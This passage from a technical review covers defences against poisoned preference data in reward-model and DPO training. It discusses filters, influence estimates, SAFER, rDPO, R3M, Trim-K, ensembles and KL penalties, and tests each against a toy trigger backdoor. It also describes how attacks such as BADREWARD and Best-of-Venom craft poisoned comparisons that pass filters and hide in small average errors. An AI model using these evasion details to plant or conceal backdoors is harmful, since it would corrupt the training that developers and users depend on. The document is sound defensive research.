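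A nearest-neighbour check uses the rest of the dataset as the second judgement. The developer converts the prompts and answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each comparison, the filter finds the most similar comparisons in the dataset. It flags the original comparison if most of the annotators of those similar comparisons preferred the opposite kind of answer. In 2018, Paudice and colleagues proposed using nearest neighbours to find flipped labels, according to Pathmanathan and colleagues.

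Suppose the filter compares each label with those of 11 honestly labelled neighbours, and honest annotators prefer the harmless answer 75% of the time. It flags 97% of the comparisons in which an attacker preferred the harmful answer, but also 27% of the honest ones. If the embeddings instead group prompts by the trigger, each poisoned comparison's neighbours are also poisoned and their labels all agree, so the filter flags none of the poisoned comparisons.

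### Estimating the influence of each comparison

The filters above judge whether a label looks wrong, whereas influence estimates measure what a comparison does to the trained model. They approximate how the model's performance on a trusted set of comparisons, called the validation set, would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. For a comparison $d$, the estimate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

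Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the comparison's loss, the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. $\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the validation set. $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how firmly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. If the result is positive, giving the comparison more weight makes the model worse on the trusted validation data.

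In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this practical for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. $H$ is too large to invert directly, so they approximated it and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. This made the calculation about 2.5 times as fast as earlier methods.

One study tested whether influence estimates could find flipped labels in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one training set, 6.56% of the labels were flipped to favour longer answers, and in the other, 4.17% were flipped to favour sycophantic ones. The estimates for length bias used a validation set of 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, while those for sycophancy used only 171 comparisons. In both cases, influence estimates found the flipped labels better than GPT-4o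 and several methods that look for statistical outliers.

Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original data, without flipping any labels themselves. People reviewed 100 of the comparisons it flagged and judged 47 to be mislabelled. The list is useful to a reviewer, but deleting all 100 would remove slightly more good comparisons than bad ones.

The simulated biases affected ordinary prompts, so an ordinary validation set could reveal them. It may miss a backdoor, which affects only prompts containing the trigger. In the toy reward model from the worked example, training can fit the poisoned comparisons by changing only $b$, which affects the reward only when the trigger is present. If the validation set doesn't contain the trigger, its loss doesn't depend on $b$, and the estimated influence of every poisoned comparison is zero. A real reward model won't separate triggered from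 ordinary behavior so neatly, but the signal may still be weak.

Like gold questions, a validation set has to contain the trigger, so the developer can only build one for a topic, tone or date they already suspect. The sycophancy result suggests that a couple of hundred comparisons might be enough for each set.

### Using the reward model's internal features

*SAFER* uses a reward model's internal activity to look for suspicious comparisons. When a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a single number may help represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large collection. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

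The researchers trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from two publicly available safety datasets, starting from the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, at most 64 of them active at once, on general web text and then on the safety data.

To find the features related to safety, the researchers measured how much more active each feature was in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They took the features with the largest differences, had GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and kept the 32 that scored 5. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

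Every comparison then gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Phi(y_l)}{|y_l|}$$

$\Phi$ is the total activity of the features linked to safe answers minus the total for those linked to unsafe ones. The researchers measured it on each prompt and answer together, then divided it by the number of tokens in that text. A low score suggests that the annotator preferred the less safe answer.

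The researchers removed the lowest-scoring comparisons, trained new reward models on the rest, and tested them on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. They compared this with removing comparisons at random, by the gap between a reward model's scores, or by GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The table shows the safety scores. With nothing removed, the 1B model scored 92.3 and the 3B model scored 94.9.

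| Model and method | 2% removed | 4% removed | 6% removed | 8% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| 1B, reward gap | 92.7 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| 1B, GPT-4o-mini | 92.8 | 92.6 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| 1B, *SAFER* | 93.1 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| 3B, random | 94.6 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| 3B, reward gap | 95.4 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
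| 3B, *SAFER* | 95.4 | 96.5 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 95.8 |

*SAFER* did best at every level, but its largest gain was less than two points. Random removal moved the 1B model's score by up to a point, so some of the smaller gains could be chance. Another table in the paper gives 92.9 instead of 93.4 for removing 8% of the 1B model's data. When the researchers took the features from an earlier layer, removing comparisons brought almost no improvement.

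There is better evidence that the score identifies comparisons that influence the reward model. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, chosen with the help of the score, lowered the 1B model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, and flipping 5% chosen the same way lowered it to 71.8. With a random 5% flipped, it was 92.8.

But the researchers tested removal on ordinary data, so we don't know how many planted comparisons it would find. In the worked example, the poisoned comparisons would get low scores because the annotator preferred a harmful answer, but so would many honest comparisons in which annotators did the same. A backdoor that promotes a brand or makes medical advice less accurate might not activate any of the 32 safety features, so the developer would first have to find features related to that failure.

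Some honest comparisons get low scores because the annotator correctly chose the better answer. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to poison the atmosphere in a story. The annotator preferred an answer about creating a sense of foreboding to one that refused to help with poisoning living beings, and the comparison scored −1.39. Deleting many comparisons like this might teach the model to refuse harmless requests more often.

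### Poisoned comparisons that look normal

An attacker who supplies the answers doesn't need wrong labels. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *BADREWARD* with models that generate images from text. Their attacker supplied pictures for annotators to compare but had no control over the labels. The pictures looked natural to people, but the reward model's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, represented them as if they contained something else. Honest annotators could therefore label them sensibly and still teach the reward model a false preference.

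In one test, the attacker wanted prompts containing the word "old" to produce pictures of people wearing glasses. The unpoisoned image model did this about a tenth of the time. Poisoning 3% of the reward model's training data raised the rate to between 92% and 100% when the poisoned pictures openly showed glasses, and to between 73% and 83% when they looked natural. A second annotator would have found little to object to in the natural-looking pictures.

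This attack may not work as well on text, because annotators can read any changed words in an answer, whereas they can miss small changes to thousands of pixels. The reward model also relied on a widely available image encoder that stayed fixed during training. Duan and colleagues suggest looking for pictures whose encoded features don't fit their prompts, monitoring unusual reward gaps, and checking scores against other models, but they didn't test these defences.

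In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues generated poisoned answers from honest ones. They measured the two as similar in meaning and wording, and inferred that neither anomaly detection nor clustering would easily remove the poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that some selected poisoned comparisons passed existing anomaly detectors.

Removing half of the poisoned comparisons may not help much. When Baumgärtner and colleagues cut the number in HH-RLHF from 2,000 to 1,000, the rate at which the reward model preferred the attacker's answers to good honest ones fell only from 88% to 86%. However, the model became much worse at distinguishing the intended praise or criticism from its opposite. On the Reddit data, cutting the number from 3,500 to 2,000 had more effect, lowering the rate from 90% to 79%.

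A smaller reward model, which might have been less able to learn an exception from a few examples, reduced only part of the attack's effect on HH-RLHF. It gave the attacker's critical answers the higher score 54% of the time, compared with 80% for the larger model, but it gave the praising answers the higher score almost as often as the larger model did. On the Reddit data, the smaller model was no safer.

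A more promising defence was to keep the reward model's training data separate from the data used for supervised fine-tuning. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select the best answers from poisoned policies. Few of the selected answers mentioned the target when the policies had been through only supervised fine-tuning or one round of best-of-N training. But once most of the answers mentioned the target, the clean model selected those too. The researchers didn't train a policy on these selections, so the test only suggests how the defence would perform in training. They recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

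### Looking for groups instead of single comparisons

Poisoned comparisons may look normal individually but still make the whole set look unusual. Each *Best-of-Venom* attack on HH-RLHF added 2,000 comparisons to about 44,000 honest ones, and all 2,000 mentioned the same target. In the attack where the target was a soft drink, counting names would probably have shown that the drink came up surprisingly often in conversations about wrinkles and caffeine.

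To audit for such groups, the developer sorts the comparisons by who supplied them, by topic, and by every word, name, tone or date that occurs more than a few times. For each group, the developer calculates the share that a filter flagged and compares it with the share flagged in the rest of the dataset.

Grouping the flagged comparisons, for example by annotator, makes a mediocre filter much more useful. Suppose one annotator supplied 4,000 comparisons, including all 200 poisoned ones, and the filter catches 90% of poisoned comparisons and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It should flag about 370 of this annotator's comparisons, but only about 200 of the 4,000 from an honest colleague. Chance would typically move the colleague's count by about 14, so the difference is easy to see. The difference is even clearer when the developer groups comparisons by the trigger, because the filter should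 flag about 180 of the 200 poisoned comparisons, compared with about 10 in an honest group of the same size.

The approach can work even when honest annotators often disagree. If a quarter of honest labels favour the harmful answer, a group of ten honest labels has about a one-in-a-million chance of all favouring it. An audit of a million different words and phrases might find one such group by chance, but a group of 20 such labels would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

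These calculations assume that honest disagreement is spread evenly, which it isn't. A difficult subject or a misleading instruction can also make a group of comparisons look suspicious, so people need to review them before accusing anyone of poisoning them.

The developer also has to sort the flagged comparisons by the right feature. Software can list every unusual string, but angry prompts with different wordings won't appear as one group unless someone thinks to classify prompts by tone. A common topic is even harder to spot as the trigger, because honest comparisons about it dilute the poisoned ones. If the filter doesn't flag the poisoned comparisons, as with natural-looking images, sorting won't help, and the developer can only look for sources or features that are surprisingly common.

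### Deleting, down-weighting or relabelling

Deleting all 2,170 flagged comparisons is quick, but it also removes 1,990 honest judgements, many of them about borderline cases. *SAFER* suggests that this is why removing more than 4% of the data didn't bring further gains.

Deletion also makes honest annotators appear to agree more than they do. If all 1,990 deleted honest comparisons came from the quarter in which annotators preferred the harmful answer, the reward model's gap between harmless and harmful answers on ordinary prompts would grow from 1.10 to 1.32. The larger gap might be welcome for dangerous requests, but not where the minority had good reason to object to a needless refusal.

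Down-weighting keeps every comparison but multiplies its loss by a number below one. It does less damage than removal when the filter is wrong, so it suits ordinary label noise. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), existing methods for making training on a fixed preference dataset more robust mostly addressed random noise or changes in the data, not attackers.

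Relabelling by people who can't see the original label takes longer. At 100 comparisons a day, one person would need about 22 days to relabel 2,170 comparisons, compared with 400 days for the whole dataset.

The table applies each choice to the worked example. It gives the reward gap between the harmless and the harmful answer that minimises the reward model's loss, once for an invented trigger and once for a topic that also has 400 honest comparisons. The filter catches 180 of the 200 poisoned comparisons, and new labels favour the harmless answer 75% of the time. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the few honest comparisons on the topic that the filter would flag.

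| Treatment of flagged comparisons | Invented trigger | Topic with 400 honest comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | Order reverses | 0 |
| Delete | Order reverses | 0.92 |
| Reduce weight to one tenth | Order reverses | 0.78 |
| Relabel | 0.73 | 0.97 |

If the trigger is invented, deleting the flagged comparisons leaves 20 poisoned ones and no honest ones to offset them. In real training, 20 may be too few to reverse the order, but no experiment described here tested so few. Relabelling the 180 flagged comparisons turns most of them into honest comparisons containing the trigger, and these outweigh the 20 that the filter missed.

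Swapping the flagged labels automatically would also produce that evidence and save the 22 days. But it would reverse 1,990 honest labels too, and the developer would be training on the filter's output instead of human judgement.

Relabelling works only if the prompt and answers are safe to keep. If the attacker supplied the text or images, a new label may not remove the harm, so the developer should delete the comparison. If an audit shows that one source supplied many such comparisons, it is safer to remove everything from that source, including comparisons that no filter flagged.

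## Training reward models and policies that tolerate bad labels

Screening will miss some poisoned comparisons, so a developer may also want a training method that a few bad labels can't easily steer. Most such methods change how strongly each label pushes on the model. The worked example, in which 200 of 40,000 comparisons contain an invented trigger, shows how this affects a backdoor. Once the model has learned the other prompts through ordinary training, each of these 200 comparisons pushes it towards the harmful answer with a strength of 0.75, and no honest comparison pushes it the other way.

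### Correcting for random mistakes

Chowdhury and colleagues designed noise-corrected DPO, or rDPO, in 2024 for labels that flip at random. Let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be the usual DPO loss for one comparison, where $z$ measures how far the policy favours the preferred answer. If the developer thinks that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, rDPO replaces that loss with

$$\hat\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

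Here $\ell(-z)$ is the loss the comparison would have had with the opposite label. If each label really does flip with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of the new loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(z) = \ell(z)$$

The random flips therefore cancel on average, and training behaves as if the labels were clean.

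Differentiating the new loss shows what happens when the flips aren't random. The strength of each label's push becomes

$$\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO push, and rDPO adds the same constant to it for every label. On ordinary prompts, the extra pushes from right and wrong labels partly offset each other, which corrects for the noise. On triggered prompts, every label favors the response the attacker wants, so the correction speeds up the reversal. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, the extra push is 0.75, which doubles the total for a poisoned comparison whose ordinary push is 0.75. The extra push never fades, so the gap keeps growing at a steady pace when ordinary DPO would slow down.

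*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* compared rDPO with ordinary DPO on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, using a simple linear policy in place of a full language model. It measured how far each policy was from one trained on clean labels, using the average KL divergence over 100 candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts (zero means no difference). With 30% of labels flipped at random, rDPO reduced the distance from DPO's 0.041 to 0.010. When the attacker chose which 30% to flip to steer the policy towards a target, rDPO increased the distance from 0.289 to 1.079, even though rDPO was given the true share of flipped labels.

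In the *POISONBENCH* tests, which used a real language model, Fu and colleagues found an average attack success of 28.59 with rDPO and 29.96 with DPO. They judge rDPO more harshly than those averages suggest, but such a small difference is still a poor result for a method designed to tolerate bad labels.

### An error term for each comparison

rDPO treats every label as equally likely to be wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison its own error term $\delta_i$:

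$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + \delta_i\big)$$

A large $\delta_i$ explains why an annotator chose the worse answer without requiring the reward model to score that answer highly. To stop the model from explaining away every label, training adds a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ to each comparison's loss. The best value of the error term then has a simple formula, so computing it costs almost nothing:

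$$\delta_i = \max\Big\{\log\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\Big) - \big[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big],\; 0\Big\}$$

Substituting this value into the loss shows that R3M caps the push from any label at $\lambda$. Labels that are already plausible under the model push as before, and the rest push with strength $\lambda$, however implausible they are.

In the worked example with $\lambda$ at 0.3, each poisoned comparison pushes with a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.75. The cap also applies to comparisons from the quarter of honest annotators who preferred the harmful answer, so the gap on ordinary prompts widens from 1.10 to 2.20. Together, these changes make the reversal on triggered prompts take about four times as long, but they don't prevent it, because nothing pushes the other way.

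The error terms could also help a developer find bad labels early in training, when the poisoned comparisons have large error terms. Once the reward model has learned the backdoor, it assigns the attacker's labels a high probability and the error terms return to zero. A developer who checks them only at the end of training could therefore miss the poisoned comparisons.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on Llama 2 7B by combining it with DPO. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained policy's answers to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained policy's answers.

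| Method | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.88% | 57.71% |
| R3M with DPO | 64.13% | 62.13% |
| DPO after deleting doubtful comparisons | 55.13% | 62.63% |
| IPO | 54.5% | 55.06% |

These results are from the original datasets, in which the researchers flipped no labels. R3M gave a positive error term to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarisation ones. Claude agreed with the human label less often on those comparisons than on the others, so the method seems to pick out doubtful labels. The gain of about four percentage points is 34 or 35 prompts out of 800, so part of it could be due to chance.

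The researchers also flipped some of the language labels at random, and R3M again did better than DPO. They tested more systematic mistakes only on simulated robots. One test reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons, where one robot movement was far better than the other. Perfect training would score 1. With about a quarter of the labels reversed, ordinary reward models scored 0.09, 0.21 and 0.08 on the three robots. R3M scored higher on each, at 0.21, 0.26 and 0.16, but the robots still mostly failed to learn their tasks.

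### What R3M's theorem promises

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. With $s$ wrong labels among $n$ comparisons, their bound is

$$\text{mean squared error in the score gaps} \;\le\; \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C_0\,m}{n}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible prompt-answer pairs, $C_0$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards and the error terms can be. The term with $m$ shrinks toward zero as the data grows, but the term with $s/n$, the share of wrong labels, does not shrink if an attacker supplies a fixed share of the data.

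Since $\gamma$ can't exceed 1/4, the remaining error allowance is at least 256 times the share of wrong labels. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the allowance is at least 1.28, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.13 in each gap. The gap in the worked example is 1.10, so the theorem's bound would hold even for a reward model that had learned nothing.

Another problem is that the theorem sets the penalty at a level that corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the formula for $\delta_i$. There, the formula makes every error term zero, because any increase in $\delta_i$ adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. R3M then becomes an ordinary reward model with the same limits on its scores, so the theorem gives the developer no new guarantee, and the evidence for R3M comes from its experiments.

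### Protecting against an attacker who reads the data first

A stronger kind of guarantee covers any attack that changes a limited share of the data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) uses a contamination model in which the attacker inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons in any way, including the answers and labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) uses a narrower version in which the attacker can change only labels. In both models, the attacker knows more than a hired annotator does, so a defence that works against this attacker should also work against an annotator who corrupts the same share.

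Mandal and colleagues train the reward model on whichever $(1-\varepsilon)N$ of the $N$ comparisons it can explain best:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{i\in S} \log P_\theta(\text{label}_i)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the reward model's parameters and $S$ the set of comparisons kept for training. In practice, the method alternates between dropping the labels that are least likely under the model and retraining on the rest.

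In the worked example, dropping 0.5% of the data removes 200 comparisons. But honest annotators also preferred a harmful answer in 9,950 comparisons, and before the model has learned the trigger, it assigns their labels the same low probability as the attacker's 200. Dropping 200 of these 10,150 comparisons at random would remove about four poisoned ones.

The theorem still guarantees that the policy loses little performance, almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$ in the best case, because it assumes that honest comparisons cover everything the model has to learn. The number $\xi$ measures this coverage by how much the comparisons vary along the least-covered feature. The theorem requires $\xi$ to be at least $5\varepsilon$, and the main error term grows in proportion to $\varepsilon/\xi$. If no honest annotator uses the trigger, honest comparisons don't vary along the trigger feature, so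 $\xi$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

Mandal and colleagues also prove results under weaker assumptions, where the loss shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or more slowly. Their models are linear and their only simulations use a simple grid world, so it is not yet known how the method would work on a language model. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2025 that the results in an earlier version of the paper were either weaker than necessary or had gaps in their proofs. Mandal and colleagues revised it in July 2026.

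Zhou and colleagues found that when a developer randomises labels to protect annotators' privacy, corruption is harder to defend against if it happens after the randomisation. They proved this for linear models and saw the same difference in experiments with GPT-2. Suppose the developer flips a quarter of all labels at random, so that nobody can be sure what any annotator chose, and then corrects for this in training. The correction has to double each label's influence, as in rDPO. A dishonest annotator gains nothing from this, because the randomisation has already halved the average influence of their labels. But an intruder who changes labels after the randomisation gets the full doubled influence.

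### How a small average error can hide a complete failure

These theorems bound average error, so a guarantee can hold and still not protect against a backdoor. Suppose a reward model is perfect on ordinary prompts but reverses the correct ranking on triggered ones, turning a reward gap of +1.10 into −1.10. The error on each triggered comparison is 2.20, or about 4.8 when squared. If triggered comparisons make up 0.5% of the data, the mean squared error is only about 0.024, and most researchers would be satisfied with a bound that small.

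The same is true of the finished policy, whose performance is an average over users' prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the policy always answers it harmfully, average performance falls by one ten-thousandth of the difference between a good answer and a harmful one. To rule out the backdoor, a theorem would have to limit the error on each kind of prompt separately. No theorem can do that for prompts where the attacker supplied all the evidence, unless it assumes that what the model learns from other prompts also applies to them.

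### How much one flipped label can change

We can get a more concrete idea of an attacker's power by calculating the effect of a single flip. This is easy in a log-linear policy, which describes each prompt and answer by a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$ and learns only how to weight them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y)\big)$$

Let $v_i = \psi(x_i,y_w) - \psi(x_i,y_l)$ be the difference between the two answers in comparison $i$. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(z_i)$ with $z_i = \beta(\theta^\top v_i - b_i)$, where $b_i$ comes from the reference model and doesn't change during training. The gradient of this loss is

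$$g_i = -\beta\big(1-\sigma(z_i)\big)v_i$$

Flipping the label changes the sign of both $v_i$ and $z_i$. Since $1-\sigma(-z_i) = \sigma(z_i)$, the gradient becomes

$$g_i^{\text{flip}} = \beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,v_i$$

Subtracting one from the other removes everything that depends on $\theta$:

$$g_i^{\text{flip}} - g_i = \beta v_i$$

Flipping a label removes a push of $1-\sigma(z_i)$ in one direction and adds a push of $\sigma(z_i)$ in the other. These add up to one, so the flip has the same effect on the gradient throughout training. The size of that effect, $s_i = \beta\|v_i\|$, depends only on how different the two answers are, and anyone with the data can calculate it without knowing whether the label is right.

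This identity gives a lower limit on the number of flips an attacker needs. Suppose the attacker wants training to settle at some target $\theta^\dagger$. Training settles where the total gradient is zero, so the flips have to cancel the gradient that the honest labels would produce there. If $F$ is the average loss with honest labels and $s_{\max}$ is the largest effect of any single flip, the number of flips $K$ must satisfy

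$$K \;\ge\; \frac{N\,\|\nabla F(\theta^\dagger)\|}{s_{\max}}$$

If the developer doubles the amount of similar honest data, the attacker needs at least twice as many flips. So when honest comparisons oppose the attacker's aim, the attack's success depends on the share of corrupted labels rather than their number. But if the target differs from the honest policy only on prompts that honest comparisons don't cover, $\nabla F(\theta^\dagger)$ is close to zero and the limit offers no protection.

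Published results on steering a whole policy fit this pattern. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them. In 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai, who also wrote the defence paper, designed attacks that flip selected existing labels. In tests on three datasets, flipping 5% of labels fell short of the required change in the gradient by 67% to 70%. The shortfall was about half when 10% were flipped, about a quarter at 20%, and 10% to 17% at 30%. Even an attacker who could see all the data had to corrupt a large share of it to redirect the whole policy, much as Pathmanathan and colleagues found for DPO without a trigger.

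### Removing the labels that could do the most damage

Because a developer can calculate $s_i$ in advance, Trim-K Robust-DPO can remove the comparisons whose labels could do the most harm if flipped. The developer estimates $K$, the largest number of labels an attacker could have flipped, removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest $s_i$, and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight. Neither version tries to identify which labels are wrong.

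The table shows how far each policy is from the one trained on clean labels. Each of the three attacks flipped 30% of the labels. The penalty discourages moving the parameters away from the reference model, much as the KL penalty does.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest effects | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
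| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the labels that Trim-K removes, but it did worse than no defence against the targeted attack. There, it removed 48,000 comparisons, of which only 20,232 had flipped labels. The other nearly 28,000 were honest comparisons with especially large effects. The poisoning rate in the remaining data fell only from 30% to about 25%.

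Adding the penalty reduced the distance under the targeted attack to 0.118, but the penalty alone gave 0.130, so it accounted for most of the reduction. A method designed for changes in the population of annotators did better, at 0.103. Another method, which gives less weight to comparisons that the policy fits badly, did much worse, at 1.066. If the policy has already learned the attacker's labels, this method gives less weight to the honest comparisons, because those are the ones the policy fits badly.

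In the no-attack column, $K$ is set to zero, as if the developer knew there was no attack. A developer who removed 30% of clean data as a precaution would get a distance of 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with the softer version.

Trim-K comes with a guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't show that trimming helps. Without a defence, $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ largest scores divided by $N$. The limit with Trim-K is

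$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)} + \frac{K\delta}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest score and $\delta$ is the largest score among the comparisons that remain. The sum is the limit for undefended training, and the other terms can't be negative. If every score were 1 and $K$ were 30% of the data, the limit would be 0.3 without a defence and about 1.03 with Trim-K. Real trimming usually does less harm than this formula allows. But the researchers themselves say that their guarantee doesn't rank methods, and a developer can't use it to choose Trim-K over ordinary DPO.

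The score is also only weakly related to whether a comparison contains a trigger. In the worked example, the attacker swaps the labels on the same kinds of answers that honest annotators compare, so the poisoned comparisons should have ordinary scores. Setting $K$ to 200 would remove about one of the 200 poisoned comparisons. Setting it to 30% of the data would remove about 60, and there would still be no honest comparisons to counteract the remaining 140.

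$K$ is also difficult to choose in practice. On data with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers picked the value that brought each policy closest to a cleanly trained one. That value was at least 20%, as the guarantee requires, in only 15 of 36 cases. For plain Trim-K, the best choice was nearly always to remove nothing. Choosing $K$ this way also requires a cleanly trained policy, which a developer could use instead.

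All of these experiments used fixed text features and very small models. In a full language model, the features change during training, so the effect of a flip also changes and the identity no longer gives a fixed score. In a test on a network with eight hidden units, Trim-K with the penalty reached 0.115, the penalty alone 0.141, ordinary DPO 0.213 and Trim-K alone 0.297. The methods ranked in the same order as before, and recalculating the scores during training helped a little, but this network was still far smaller than a chat model.

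### Combining several reward models

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can train several reward models and combine them. An ensemble of $m$ models might use the average score

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_{\phi_j}(x,y)$$

or the median. Weight averaging combines the models' parameters instead, $\bar\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j\phi_j$, and produces one model that costs no more to run than any of the originals. It works best if all the models started from the same parameters and haven't moved far apart.

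Developers mostly use ensembles to stop a policy from exploiting one reward model's mistakes. That works if the models make different mistakes, but five models trained on the same poisoned data will all learn the same backdoor. Dividing the data among them at random doesn't solve this, because each model would get about 40 of the 200 poisoned comparisons, the same 0.5% poisoning rate, and still no honest comparisons containing the trigger.

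Dividing the data by annotator works much better. If one person supplied all 200 poisoned comparisons, only one of five reward models is trained on the trigger. Nothing in the other four models' training data links the trigger to a preference. If the trigger doesn't affect their scores, they keep their gap of 1.10 in favour of the harmless answer, and the median gap stays at 1.10. An attacker would need accomplices in two other groups to reverse the median.

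An average offers weaker protection. The four unpoisoned models score the harmful answer lower than the safe one by a total of about 4.4, so the poisoned model can reverse the average by scoring it higher by more than that. Averaging the models' parameters gives the same result in the toy formula. The poisoned model may also learn its backdoor more thoroughly than before, because the 200 poisoned comparisons now make up 2.5% of its training data.

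Before using the median of several reward models' scores in PPO, the developer has to put the scores on a common scale. Comparisons determine only the gaps between a model's scores for answers to the same prompt, so one model may score everything ten points higher than another. The developer can correct for this by subtracting each model's score for a standard answer to the prompt from its scores for other answers.

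These results come from the toy model, and no test on poisoned preference data has confirmed them. The closest evidence is from *BadJudge*, where merging models worked, but nobody trained a policy on those judges' scores.

Taking the median also filters out honest specialists. If all the comparisons about a drug interaction come from annotators in one group, four of the five reward models have no training data on it, and their scores will decide the result. The developer can reduce this problem by placing specialists in different groups, if there are enough of them. Each reward model also trains on only a fifth of the data, so it will probably be less accurate on ordinary prompts.

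### Limiting how far training can go

A stronger KL penalty weakens a backdoor, but it also limits what good feedback can achieve. Suppose the reference model answers harmfully 10% of the time. The reward model prefers the harmless answer by 1.10 on ordinary prompts and the harmful one by 1.10 when the trigger is present. The formula for the best policy then gives these rates of harmful answers:

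| Penalty strength $\beta$ | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.0002% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 12% | 8.2% |

With $\beta$ at 5, the backdoor has almost no effect, but the safety training has almost none either. A developer might accept the tradeoff in the third row for a product in which a triggered failure would be disastrous, but most would not want to raise the rate of harmful answers on ordinary prompts to nearly 4% to guard against an attack that may never happen.

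Experiments with Trim-K on HH-RLHF show a similar trade-off. Its penalty moved a policy trained on clean data to a distance of 0.069, further than randomly flipping 30% of the labels moved an unprotected policy. The results show that whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on the size of the attack. The experiments measured distance using only two answers per prompt, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

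| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with the penalty | Trim-K with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

At 5% and 10% corruption, the defence moved the policy further from the clean one than the attack did. A single dishonest annotator is unlikely to corrupt more than 10% of the labels, so by this measure a developer mainly worried about such annotators would have done better with ordinary DPO. But the measure is an average, so it can't show whether the penalty would have weakened a backdoor on rare prompts.

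IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, limits training in another way. Let $u$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, before it is multiplied by $\beta$. IPO replaces that loss with

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(u - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

When all the labels agree, as they do on triggered prompts, DPO keeps increasing $u$, whereas IPO stops at $1/(2\beta)$. DPO would therefore keep strengthening the attacker's preference. IPO still reverses the order, but the reversed preference is only twice as strong as the honest one on ordinary prompts, where a quarter of the labels disagree.

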